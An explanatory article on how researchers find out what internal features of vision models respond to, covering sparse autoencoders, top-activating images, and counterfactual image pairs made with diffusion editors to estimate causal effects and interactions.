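# Using edited images from generative models to find out what a visual feature responds to

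## Why is it hard to say what a feature in a vision model responds to?

A vision model is a neural network that takes an image and produces an output, such as the name of the object in the picture. To do this, the network computes thousands of intermediate numbers. A *feature* is any such internal quantity that has a value for each image, and that value is its *activation*. The simplest feature is a single neuron. A feature can also be a channel of a convolutional network, which applies one small filter at every position in the image; researchers often average its responses over all positions to get one number. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, treat any function that turns an input into a single number as a feature. A *feature description* is a word, phrase or sentence that states what the feature responds to. According to the same paper, a good description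 should let a reader predict which images will produce a high activation and which will not.

Such descriptions have practical uses, which depend on the descriptions being right. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) used them to find neurons that responded to human faces even though faces were blurred in the training images. They also found neurons that responded to text that happened to accompany certain classes of image, and deleting those neurons made the classifier more robust.

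### Neurons that respond to several things

Some features are hard to describe because they respond to more than one kind of thing. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When researchers generated images to maximize the neuron's activation, they got eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. These have no obvious trait in common, which suggests that the neuron isn't responding to something subtle that cats and cars share. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*.

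The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a model represents many more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping combinations of neurons for different concepts. This works fairly well as long as only a few of the concepts appear in any one image. However, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), neurons with one meaning and neurons with several can occur in the same layer, perhaps because the most frequent or important concepts get their own neurons.

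A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is an attempt to undo the mixing. It is a separate network trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a few active features out of many, and researchers call each of these features a *latent*. Let v be the list of numbers that one layer of the vision model produces for an image. In the simplest design, an encoder turns v into a list z, usually a much longer one:

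z = ReLU(E(v − b))

Here E is a learned matrix, b is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A decoder with its own learned matrix D then rebuilds the original as v̂ = Dz + b. Training minimises

‖v − v̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

which is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of the activations. The penalty pushes most entries of z to zero, and λ sets how hard it pushes. A common variant drops the penalty and simply keeps the k largest entries.

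Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained SAEs on CLIP, a model that learns from captioned pictures to give an image and its matching text similar internal representations. They scored each feature by how much the images that activate it resemble one another. In every layer they tested, the best original neuron scored 0.01, while the best latent of an SAE no wider than the layer scored at least 0.57. These are the top scores in each layer, so they are weak evidence about a typical latent. People who were shown two sets of images and asked which was more focused on a single concept agreed with the score 79% of the time.

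More recently, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the evidence on the interpretability of SAE latents is inconclusive. They compared the standard measures of SAE quality with a more direct test, in which a language model predicts a latent's activations from a description of it. The standard measures correlated neither with this test nor with one another. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, add that the latents an SAE finds depend on the data used to train it. Even when a latent does respond to one thing, somebody still has to work out what that thing is.

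### Labelling a feature by its top-activating images

Researchers usually work out what a feature responds to by running a large collection of images through the model, picking out the *top-activating images*, meaning those on which the feature's activation is highest, and naming what they share. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses a procedure typical of current practice. It gives the 25 training images that activate a latent most strongly to GPT-5.5, a *vision-language model* (VLM), which takes images and text as input and answers in text. It instructs the VLM to describe the visual pattern or theme common to the images, and uses the answer as the label.

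Automatic labelling goes back to *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017). The paper introduced Broden, a collection of images with labels for about 1,200 visual concepts, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each channel, the method selected the image regions where the channel's activation was in the top 0.5%, measured their overlap with the regions labelled for each concept, and named the channel after the best match if the overlap was large enough. It could only assign names that were in Broden.

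Hernandez and colleagues removed that limit with MILAN, a method that writes free-form phrases. They collected 60,000 human descriptions of what sets of highly activating image regions had in common, and trained a captioning model on them. For a new neuron, MILAN takes the 15 top-activating images and looks for a description that is much more probable given those images than for neurons in general, which discourages vague answers. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) then removed the need for human labels. It used CLIP to score how well each of 20,000 common English words fits each image, and chose the word whose scores best matched the feature's activations. It could label all the neurons in five layers of a standard classifier in four minutes.

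Methods of this kind easily produce reassuring results. Bau and colleagues showed people the 15 image regions that most strongly activated a channel and asked whether the proposed name described most of them. For the last convolutional layer of one network, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic names, against 91% of the names that people had written. But a rater who sees only the images that activate a feature most can confirm only that the thing named is present in them, not that it has anything to do with the activation.

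### The spider-web feature

*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where the difference matters, in an SAE with 49,152 latents trained on one of the later layers of a CLIP model. Nearly all of the top-activating images for latent 17170 contain spiders, so existing labelling methods called it "spider" or "garden spider". However, the fifth-highest image shows a web with no spider, while the other top images contain both.

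The team tested the labels by having a generative model draw new pictures from each one and measuring how strongly the latent activated on them. The latent activated only weakly on pictures drawn from the spider labels, but strongly on those drawn from "spider web". The team's own method had produced that label by also considering similar images with low activation. So the latent apparently responds to the web, and spiders appear in the images that activate it because they sit in webs.

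The evidence is good but not conclusive. One photograph of an empty web shows that the latent can activate without a spider, but the background, camera distance or light in that photograph might also matter. The generated pictures have a similar weakness. When a model generates "a spider web" from scratch, it also generates everything around the web, so its pictures differ from the spider pictures in many ways.

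Researchers knew about this kind of confusion long before SAEs. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that people lacked clear language to distinguish an object detector from a texture detector that is highly correlated with an object. The two can look the same on the images in an ordinary dataset.

### Three faults in a description

The description "spider" is wrong because spiders tend to appear alongside what the feature responds to but do not themselves activate it. Descriptions can also be too broad or too narrow. It helps to distinguish these three faults because they require different checks.

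Bouanani and colleagues' method labelled one neuron in ResNet-50, an image classifier, "thatch palm", a particular kind of palm tree. One rival method's description was "resort area", which names a place where such palms often grow rather than the palm itself. Another's was "palm", which is too broad. A description can also be too narrow, as when MILAN's description of a neuron that responds to both dog faces and cupcakes left out the cupcakes.

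Oikarinen and colleagues use a toy example to show how a check can miss a fault. The example has six images, two of dogs and one each of a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron that activates only on the pets, meaning the dogs and the cat. The *recall* of a proposed description is the share of the activating images that fit it, and its *precision* is the share of the images that fit it that activate the neuron.

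| Description | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 |
| pet | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 |

"Animal" has perfect recall even though it is too broad. Showing people the top-activating images and asking whether the description fits measures only recall, so it cannot reveal that the description is too broad. Precision alone cannot reveal that "dog" is too narrow. Using both measures, or a score that combines them, identifies "pet" as the right description.

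Combining recall and precision doesn't help when two concepts always appear together. Suppose that every pet in these pictures wears a collar and none of the other animals does. "Collar" then has a recall and precision of 1, just like "pet".

### Why more images do not settle it

Looking at more images helps only if some of them show one candidate without the other, such as a collar without a pet. Oikarinen and colleagues show that almost all existing ways of scoring a description compare two lists. One gives the feature's activation on each image, and the other records whether, or how strongly, the description applies to each image. If collars and pets always appear together, the lists for "collar" and "pet" are identical, so any score computed this way is the same for both descriptions, however many images are used.

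Two things rarely appear together in every image, and an exception such as an empty web helps show whether a feature responds to the spider or the web. But exceptions are scarce, and a labeller who looks at a short list of top images may never see one. If one in fifty of the web photographs that strongly activate a feature lacked a spider, a random 25 of them would contain no empty web about 60% of the time. Even when an empty web appears, a person or a VLM asked for the common theme of 25 pictures may well treat it as noise.

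Looking at where in an image a feature is active helps somewhat, but it can mislead. Hernandez and colleagues describe a neuron in a scene classifier that activates on patches of grass near animals but not on grass with no animals nearby. The active region is grass, yet the animals are part of the cause. It would therefore also be a mistake to dismiss everything that seems only to co-occur with the trigger, because sometimes the feature depends on the combination.

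The meaning people assign to a feature can also depend on the dataset. Sharkey and colleagues cite work on the language model BERT in which people gave the same internal direction dramatically different meanings depending on which dataset the top-activating examples came from. They think many of the problems with this approach arise because top-activating examples give only a correlational explanation of why a feature activates. In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) similarly warn that labels based on such examples are often unreliable as causal descriptions without further experiments.

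### Changing one thing in the image

The obvious experiment is to change one property of a scene, keep the rest fixed and measure the activation again. For example, a researcher could erase only the spider from a photograph of a spider in its web. If the activation stays high, the feature was responding to something that appears with the spider. If erasing only the web makes the activation collapse, the feature was responding to the web. The altered photograph is a *counterfactual image*, a version of an image in which one property has changed and the rest is meant to stay the same. Together with the original it forms a *contrastive pair*, two similar images of which only one has the property under test. Few datasets contain the same spider with and without its web, so researchers make the missing image with a *conditional generative model*, which produces images according to an input such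 as a text, an instruction, a mask or another image. *LINE* (2026) applies this method to neurons in an image classifier, removing just the object named in a neuron's label and measuring the activation before and after. Neuroscientists face the same problem with brain scans, and *From Activation to Specificity* (2026) uses edited images to rule out background, colour and other things that occur together with the concept under study. The experiment depends on the quality of the edit, however. In *LINE* the generative model sometimes failed to remove the object or left visible artifacts, so it was unclear whether an unexpected activation came from a wrong label or a bad edit.

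## What can a pair of images that differ in one respect show?

A contrastive pair, such as a photograph of a spider in its web and a copy without the spider, gives a single number. The *activation difference* is the feature's activation on the edited image minus its activation on the original:

Δ = f(x′) − f(x)

Here x is the original image, x′ is the edited one, and f(x) is the feature's activation on x. When the edit erases the spider, Δ should be well below zero for a feature that responds to spiders and close to zero for one that responds to webs.

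A single pair is weak evidence about other photographs. The spider in this one may have been unusually large, or erasing it may have uncovered more of the web. So researchers make the same edit to many photographs and average the differences in the feature's response. When some edits add the spider and others remove it, they first flip the sign of the differences from removals, so that every difference is the response with the spider minus the response without it.

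### Interventions and correlations

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined the quantity that this average estimates. The *Causal Concept Effect* of a concept C is

CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

where I is an image, E is an average over images, and C is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. The *do* means that somebody has set C to that value, instead of collecting images that happened to have it. Statisticians know the same quantity as the average treatment effect, which is what a clinical trial measures. In the paper, f is the output of a classifier, but the definition works for any number that a network computes from an image, including a feature's activation.

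Without the *do*, the formula compares images that contain the concept with images that don't. This difference is a correlation, and it includes the influence of everything that tends to appear with the concept.

Goyal and colleagues show that correlational measures can differ from causal effects, using an artificial dataset in which each image contains one bar and a network has to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. They made 90% of the horizontal bars red and 90% of the vertical bars green, so the network could have used colour as a shortcut. With enough training data, the network's prediction stayed the same when they flipped a bar's colour and kept its position and width, so the causal effect of colour was zero. TCAV, an established method that relies on correlations, still gave colour the highest possible score. In a more extreme version, with 99% of horizontal bars and 1% of vertical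 bars in red, the network did use colour. The causal effect was 0.58, while the correlational difference was 1.00.

Nobody can flip a concept so cleanly in a photograph, so the team trained a generative model to do it and tested it on a case where they knew the true effect. They pasted an object into photographs of bathrooms and showers and trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of room apart. With the object in 99% of the bathrooms and 1% of the showers, its true effect on the classifier was 0.69, and the correlational difference was 0.84. When the generative model drew both images of each pair from scratch, using the same random code for both, the estimate was 0.65. When it started from existing photographs and changed only the object, the estimate was 0.35, which has the right sign but is about half the true effect. The model was a variational autoencoder, an older and weaker kind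 of image generator than researchers use now, but the result is a reason not to rely much on the exact size of an effect.

The definition also assumes that we can change one concept and leave all the others alone. Goyal and colleagues point out that this can fail when concepts exclude one another. For example, we cannot change a midday scene to night without also removing the midday sun.

### Counterfactuals about a single photograph

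An average can hide what happens in individual cases. *Sufficient Causes* (Pearl, 2019) gives the example of a player who wins a dollar for guessing a coin toss correctly and loses a dollar otherwise. Guessing heads instead of tails makes no difference on average, but a player who has just won knows that the other guess would have lost. Similarly, an edit could raise a feature's activation on half of the images and lower it by the same amount on the other half, for an average effect of zero. The individual differences are therefore worth examining as well as their mean.

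A claim about what would have happened in a particular case is a counterfactual. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, sets out three steps for evaluating one:

1. *Abduction*: use what actually happened to infer the unseen background conditions.
2. *Action*: change the variable in question and leave everything else in the model as it was.
3. *Prediction*: compute the outcome again.

For a photograph of a spider in a web, the background conditions include the light, the camera angle and the branches behind the web. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023) represents an image as x = g(ε, c), where c lists its known properties, ε stands for the unobserved background conditions and g is the process that produces the image. Abduction recovers ε from the photograph. Action replaces c with a new list c*, in which the spider is absent. Prediction then gives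 the counterfactual image x* = g(ε, c*). The researcher runs the vision model on this image.

A generator that draws a new picture from the words "spider web" skips abduction. According to *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023), leaving out abduction turns a counterfactual question into one about interventions in general. The pictures that Bouanani and colleagues generated from their labels are therefore weaker evidence than edited photographs would be.

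Doctors can't follow this procedure with a patient because, as Pearl notes, nobody can test the same patient both with and without a treatment. Researchers can run a vision model on both versions of an image, and a trained network normally gives the same activation whenever it receives the same image, so the activation difference between the two images is exact. But the edited image may not show what the scene would have looked like without the spider. Shukla (2025), in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, warns that generative models can introduce other attributes along with the intended one, for instance by adding makeup when they change a person's gender.

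### When a feature has two possible causes

A researcher who makes too few edits can draw the wrong conclusion, even if every edit is perfect. In an invented example, three features all have an activation of 0.90 on photographs of a spider in a web.

| Image contains | Web feature | Feature that needs both | Feature that responds to either |
|---|---|---|---|
| web and spider | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
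| web only | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| spider only | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

For the web feature, the effect of the web is 0.90 − 0.12 = 0.78 when there is a spider and 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80 when there isn't. The effect of the spider is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05 with a web and 0.12 − 0.05 = 0.07 without one. The *interaction* is the amount by which the effect of one thing changes when the other is present. Here it is 0.78 − 0.80 = −0.02, or equivalently 0.05 − 0.07 = −0.02. Since the interaction is almost zero, each effect can be described well enough by a single number, about 0.79 for the web and 0.06 for the spider.

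Someone who relied on correlation would greatly overestimate the spider's effect on the web feature. Suppose that of 100 photographs, 45 show a web and a spider, 5 only a web, 5 only a spider and 45 neither. The feature's average activation is 0.82 on the photographs with a spider and 0.13 on the rest, a difference of 0.69. Adding or removing spiders in the same photographs would change the activation by an average of only 0.06.

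The other two features are harder to work out. The next table gives the activation difference for each simple edit, made either to a photograph that contains both things or to a scene that contains neither.

| Edit | Web feature | Feature that needs both | Feature that responds to either |
|---|---|---|---|
| remove the web, keep the spider | −0.78 | −0.80 | −0.05 |
| remove the spider, keep the web | −0.05 | −0.80 | −0.05 |
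| add a web to the empty scene | +0.80 | +0.05 | +0.80 |
| add a spider to the empty scene | +0.07 | +0.05 | +0.80 |
| interaction | −0.02 | +0.75 | −0.75 |

A researcher who only removes one thing at a time from top-activating images would misread both features. When the feature needs both a spider and a web, erasing either one lowers the activation by 0.80, so the feature seems to respond strongly to each, although neither does much without the other. When the feature responds to either one, each removal lowers the activation by only 0.05, so neither seems to matter. Adding a spider or a web alone to an empty scene reveals both causes of the feature that responds to either, but almost nothing about the one that needs both.

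Averaging makes this worse, because if half of the images contain a web, the average effect of a spider is 0.425 for both the feature that needs a spider and a web and the feature that responds to either. The interaction distinguishes the two features, but calculating it takes all four kinds of image. The average also depends on the starting images. For the feature that needs both objects, the average effect of a spider is 0.80 if every image contains a web, as the top-activating images would, and about 0.06 if only one image in a hundred does.

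People who study the inner workings of language models have run into the same problem. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) discuss experiments that overwrite part of a model's internal activity with values saved from a run on a different input. If an outcome needs two components, disrupting either one changes it, but restoring only one in an otherwise disrupted run has no effect. If either component is enough, restoring one brings the outcome back, but disrupting one has no effect. In their terms, disruption tests whether a component is necessary and restoration tests whether it is sufficient, and neither result implies the other. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) warns that an automated search can miss two components that are both needed, or keep only one of them, if it restores components one by one and discards any that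 seem to have no effect. An automated search through image edits could fail in the same way if it discarded every addition that did nothing by itself.

When a feature activates only if two things are present, the one that appears to be the cause depends on what the images already contain. Pearl's example is a fire, which needs both oxygen and a lit match. Almost every room contains oxygen, so striking a match is nearly always sufficient to start a fire, whereas supplying oxygen hardly ever is, because there is rarely a lit match. Section 1's neuron that activates on grass near animals seems to need both in the same way. Adding a cow to photographs of meadows should raise its activation, which would suggest that it responds to cows. Adding grass to photographs of cows in barns should also raise it, which would suggest that it responds to grass. An accurate description has to mention both.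 The neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts differs in that either one is enough to activate it.

If a photograph contains both candidates, removing each one separately and then both together produces all the images needed to calculate their interaction in that scene. But top-activating images may share something else that the feature requires and that nobody thought to remove, such as an outdoor background. To find out whether a web is sufficient in other scenes, a researcher has to add one to unrelated images, such as photographs of kitchens. The number of combinations also doubles with each candidate property. Five properties give 32 versions of every image, so the researcher has to choose which ones to try.

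### Why pairs need fewer images

A researcher could estimate the same average effect without pairs, by generating one set of random scenes with webs and another set without. This would take many more images, because activations also vary from scene to scene for reasons unrelated to webs. The two images in a pair share most of that variation, so subtracting one activation from the other removes it.

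If A and B are the activations with and without the web, the variance of their difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance is zero for unrelated images and large for good pairs, since a scene that gives a high activation with the web will tend to give a relatively high one without it. If activations have a standard deviation of 0.2 in each condition, a researcher would need about 800 unrelated images of each kind to estimate the average effect with a standard error of 0.01. If the two activations in each pair had a correlation of 0.9, about 80 pairs would be enough.

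Pairing does not remove errors that every edit shares. If the editing model slightly blurs the background whenever it erases a web, the blur affects every difference in the same way. Using more pairs then gives a more precise estimate of the combined effect of erasing the web and blurring the background, rather than the effect of erasing the web alone.

Pairs can also test explanations, because an explanation implies a prediction about how the model will react to the edit. *CEBaB* (2022) used pairs of texts to compare the actual change in a language model's output with the change that each of several leading explanation methods predicted. Most of the methods could not beat a simple baseline. The same test works for descriptions of visual features. If an edit removes a spider but leaves its web, the feature's activation should drop sharply if "spider" is the right description and barely change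 if "spider web" is.

### Graded edits

Comparing an image with a web to one without it gives only two measurements of a feature's activation. The feature might respond to thin webs but not to thick ones, or its activation might rise with the size of the web and then level off. A series of edits of increasing strength can show this because it produces a response curve instead of a single difference.

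Penzel and Denzler (2026), in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, make such edits with a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise step by step. At each step, the model estimates the noise once with an instruction, such as one to darken an animal's fur, and once without it. Call these estimates e₁ and e₀. The model then uses

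e₀ + s(e₁ − e₀)

where s, the *guidance scale*, sets how strongly the instruction affects the result. Penzel and Denzler raise s in equal steps, run the network under study on each image, and calculate the average steepness of the resulting curve, ignoring whether it goes up or down. A score of 0.01 means that the output changes by an average of one percentage point per step. With only two images, the score reduces to the size of the ordinary difference between them. Since random fluctuations also make a curve steep, they compare the score with the scores of 10,000 random reorderings of the same outputs.

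One experiment used three networks that tell cats from dogs. One learned from ordinary photographs, one from dark cats and light dogs only, and one from light cats and dark dogs only. Gradually darkening the fur of a light-coloured dog made both biased networks change their answer. The unbiased network kept answering "dog", although its output for "cat" rose. Darkening the background had little effect on any of them.

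The curves are more informative here than the scores. For this one dog, the scores for fur colour hardly differed, at 0.0109 and 0.0110 in the biased networks and 0.0099 in the unbiased one. Over all the test images of dark cats, the gap was clearer, at 0.0047 and 0.0031 in the biased networks and 0.0015 in the unbiased one. Statistical significance was little help in judging importance, since even a background effect of 0.00006 was significant.

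Penzel and Denzler also used the score to predict whether an edit would change a network's answer. The predictions were right 84% and 82% of the time for the two biased networks, while the best of the older methods, which highlight important regions of an image, reached 68% and 67%. The comparison favours their score because they calculate it from the network's outputs during the same edit whose result it predicts.

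A further experiment shows why comparing two images may not be enough. Penzel and Denzler photographed three toy animals on a turntable and measured how well CLIP matched each view to the animal's name. The match was best when the animal stood sideways and worst when it faced towards or away from the camera. Someone who compared only the front and back views could have concluded that orientation hardly matters. Penzel and Denzler compare this to a drug that helps at a moderate dose but not at a very high one, so that a trial comparing only the very high dose with no drug would find no benefit.

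All of these experiments measured the outputs of a network, but the same procedure works for the activation of an internal feature. The horizontal axis of the curve shows the guidance scale, a setting of the editing model, and doubling it does not necessarily make the fur twice as dark. So a sudden jump in the curve may mean that the feature has a threshold, or that the editing model made most of the change in one step. The turntable doesn't have this problem, because the experimenter knows the angle of each photograph.

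### Features that respond to an absence

In the examples so far, the thing being tested raised the activation. Some features instead activate more strongly when something is missing. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) call this an *encoded absence*. By their definition, a neuron encodes the absence of a concept in a given image if adding the concept would lower the neuron's activation.

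A simple circuit can produce this behaviour. The neuron receives a negative connection from an earlier neuron that detects the unwanted concept, and positive input from another source, such as a second concept or a constant. Hesse and colleagues trained a tiny network to sort images by whether they contained a green pixel. Its output for "no green pixel" had a positive connection from a channel that responded to red and blue pixels and a negative connection from one that responded to green.

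Features that are suppressed by a concept are hard to describe correctly from their top-activating images. The suppressing concept is missing from those images, so viewers are unlikely to think of it, and removal edits can't reveal it. For example, a hypothetical feature might respond to empty spider webs, with an activation of 0.90 on a web without a spider and 0.15 on a web with one. All its top images show webs, and erasing the web lowers the activation, so "spider web" looks like a good description. Only adding a spider shows that the description is incomplete. The spider also has to be added to an image on which the feature is active. Many features can't go below zero, so if the activation is already zero on an empty kitchen, adding a spider there would not change it.

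Hesse and colleagues tested for encoded absences in three standard image classifiers. For each channel or neuron in the last layer before classification, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small square of another image into a random corner of each. Some squares were chosen at random, some strongly activated the feature, and some gave it an especially low activation. The random squares controlled for the damage that any pasted square does to a picture.

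| Average activation | VGG19 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| no square | 2.98 | 0.18 | −0.14 |
| random square | 2.68 | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| most activating square | 3.88 | 0.25 | −0.17 |
| least activating square | 0.94 | 0.03 | −0.24 |

In VGG19 and ResNet-50, pasting in the least activating squares removed most of the activation, while random squares removed only about a tenth of it. This is strong evidence that something in the least activating squares suppresses the features. The result for ViT-B/16 is less clear, because random squares account for 0.04 of the 0.10 drop. The team also tried an earlier method that finds concepts that don't overlap with a neuron's active regions and adds them to the neuron's description with a "not". Pasting in those concepts lowered the activation no more than random squares did, so a concept that never appears where a neuron is active does not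 necessarily suppress it.

Some of the concepts that suppress a channel seem useful for telling similar classes apart. One channel that mattered for recognizing Border Collies responded to parts of Border Collies, while parts of Leonbergers, another dog breed, suppressed it. Hesse and colleagues illustrate this with only a few selected channels, so it is unclear how general the pattern is.

A network's response to a missing feature can also matter for safety. In one collection of skin photographs, colourful patches often appear next to harmless growths, and a classifier can learn to treat a patch as a sign of harmlessness. Hesse and colleagues exaggerated this bias by putting a patch in every harmless training image and in no malignant one, then used a standard technique to stop the network from using this shortcut. When they added patches to malignant images, the network still recognized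 only 17% of them, apparently because it had learned to treat the lack of a patch as a sign of malignancy. Training against both shortcuts raised the figure to 43%, but the same network recognized 88% of malignant growths in images without patches, so the patches still had a considerable influence.

If a feature's activation goes up after an editing model erases an object, the object may have been suppressing the feature, or the feature may be responding to whatever the model put in the object's place. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that removing a concept from a natural image always affects the context to some extent.

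### What a feature responds to and what it does

Editing an image shows how a feature reacts to the change, but not whether the feature affects the model's output. A feature could respond perfectly to spider webs even if nothing else in the network depended on it. To find out what effect a feature has, researchers keep the image the same and change the feature's activation.

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, test how changing an SAE's latents affects a vision model's output. They first record the error v − v̂, the difference between a layer's activity and the SAE's reconstruction of it. They then change one latent in the list z, rebuild the activity from the altered list, and add the recorded error back so that the SAE's inaccuracy doesn't affect the result. The rest of the network runs on the altered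 activity, and they compare its output with the original.

CLIP identified the bird in one photograph as a blue jay. The researchers selected the bird's wing and found a latent whose top-activating images suggested the label "blue feathers". When they suppressed this latent, the prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. They also suppressed a "sand" latent in DINOv2, a model trained on images without text. A classifier that labels each part of a picture then labelled the sandy areas as earth or water, while its labels for the other areas stayed much the same.

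These experiments show that the latents affect the output in ways that fit the labels, but they are weaker evidence that the labels are right. The label "blue feathers" came from top-activating images, with the problems that involves. Suppressing a latent for some other mark of blue jays might also have moved the prediction to a similar bird. Recolouring the feathers in the photograph and measuring the latent's activation would test the label more directly. Stevens and colleagues present individual examples from an interactive tool, so it is hard to know how often suppressing a latent has such a clear result.

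Penzel and Denzler describe two other advantages of image edits. People can look at an edited image and see whether the edit went wrong, which they can't do with an altered list of internal numbers. An image edit can also show that a model ignores a property. If the model never learned to represent the property, its internal activity may contain nothing to change.

A researcher can combine the two kinds of experiment to find out whether a property influences the output *through* a particular feature. Suppose erasing a web changes a classifier's answer. The researcher can run the classifier on the edited image again, but set the web feature back to its value on the original. If the original answer returns, restoring that one feature was enough to undo the effect of the edit. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this kind of restoration experiment for language models, and note that it can only find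 features that deal with the difference between the two inputs. In their example, the prompt is "The Colosseum is in". Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre helps to locate where a model handles landmarks, while translating the prompt into Italian helps to locate where it handles the language. Likewise, a researcher can use a pair of photographs with and without a spider to study how a classifier uses the spider, but not how it uses the web that appears in both.

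## How does a generative model change one thing in an image and keep the rest?

Suppose a feature is highly active on a photograph of a spider in its web, and a researcher wants a copy without the web. The copy needs new content where the threads were, but the spider, the leaves and the light should stay the same. Before diffusion models, researchers mostly made such edits with *generative adversarial networks* (GANs), which turn a random code into an image in one pass. *SDEdit* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2021) describes the two usual ways of editing with GANs. One was to train a network on examples of a particular edit, which required new data for each kind of edit. The other was to search for the code that reproduces a photograph and then alter that code, but sometimes the search found no code that gave a faithful copy.

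### Adding noise and taking it away

A diffusion model learns to make images by learning to remove noise from them. In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) describe the version on which most later work builds. Training starts with a real image x₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

x_t = √ā_t · x₀ + √(1 − ā_t) · ε

The noise is a separate random number for every value in the image, with a standard deviation of 1. The number ā_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the step t goes from 1 to 1,000. With the schedule that Ho and colleagues chose, the two weights in the formula are:

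| Step t | Weight of the image | Weight of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 250 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 500 | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| 750 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

The network receives the noisy image x_t and the step number, and outputs an estimate ε̂ of the noise. Training minimises ‖ε − ε̂‖², the squared error of that estimate. Rearranging the first formula then gives an estimate of the clean image:

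x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − ā_t) · ε̂) / √ā_t

When there is a lot of noise, this estimate is a blur, because many different images could lie underneath. So the model removes only a little noise at a time:

x_{t−1} = (x_t − (1 − α_t)/√(1 − ā_t) · ε̂) / √α_t + σ_t z

Here α_t is ā_t divided by ā_{t−1}, z is fresh noise, and σ_t controls the small amount of it that is added. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise at step 1,000 and repeats this calculation down to step 1, where it leaves out the fresh noise.

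The order in which the image takes shape matters for editing. The early, noisy steps settle the overall structure and the later ones refine fine texture, according to the *FireRed-Image-Edit-1.0 Technical Report* (2026), which describes an image editor from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu.

Many models, including Stable Diffusion, apply the procedure to a compressed version of the image and then decompress the result. The compression loses some detail, so a photograph changes slightly even without an edit.

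### What the guidance strength does

A text-to-image model also receives a prompt c at every step. On its own the prompt often has too weak an effect, so most systems strengthen it with *classifier-free guidance*, a technique that Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they sometimes replaced the prompt with a blank, so that one network learned to predict noise both with and without it. Using a blank 10% or 20% of the time worked about equally well. To make an image, they combined the two predictions:

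ε̃ = (1 + w) · ε̂(x_t, c) − w · ε̂(x_t)

This is the same formula as e₀ + s(e₁ − e₀) in Section 2, with s = 1 + w. At s = 0 the prompt has no effect. At s = 1 the model uses its ordinary prediction for the prompt, and above 1 it exaggerates the difference that the prompt makes. If the prediction for one pixel is 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it, then s = 5 gives 0.70.

Roughly, stronger guidance favours images whose prompt would be easy to guess. Ho and Salimans found that it made individual images clearer but the set of images less varied. As w rose from 0.3 to 4, a standard measure of the distance between the set of generated images and the set of real ones increased from 2.4 to 21.5. Strong guidance also produced saturated colours. Both effects can mislead someone testing a feature. A web added with strong guidance is likely to be a textbook web, so the test would reveal little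 about how the feature responds to messy ones, and richer colours across the whole picture could change the activation by themselves.

### Drawing both images of a pair

A researcher who doesn't need a particular photograph can generate both images from the same starting noise, using prompts that differ in one word. The noise serves as the background conditions in Section 2, and the researcher doesn't have to infer it from a photograph because they chose it.

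Starting both images from the same noise is not enough to keep the rest of the image the same. *COCO-Counterfactuals* (Le, Lal and Howard, 2023) gives the example of a small child lounging with a remote in his hand. Changing "remote" to "toy" in the prompt may also change the child's face, the way he is lying, his clothes and the background.

They therefore used *Prompt-to-Prompt*, which works on the part of the network that connects the image to the text. At each generation step, the network calculates how strongly each word of the prompt should influence each region of the image. These weights, called *cross-attention maps*, largely determine where things appear. Prompt-to-Prompt saves the maps from the first image and reuses them when generating the second, so that the toy appears where the remote was and the child keeps his position. A setting p controls how many steps share maps. Sharing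 maps at more steps preserves more of the scene, but can prevent changes that need a different shape.

The best value of p varies from edit to edit. Le and colleagues took captions from a collection of everyday photographs and had a language model replace one noun in each. For each pair of original and edited captions, they generated 100 image pairs, with p chosen at random between 0.1 and 0.9. They kept the image pairs in which both images matched their captions well enough according to CLIP, and from these chose the pair in which the change between the images best matched the change between the captions. Of 24,508 caption pairs, 17,410 yielded at least one acceptable image pair.

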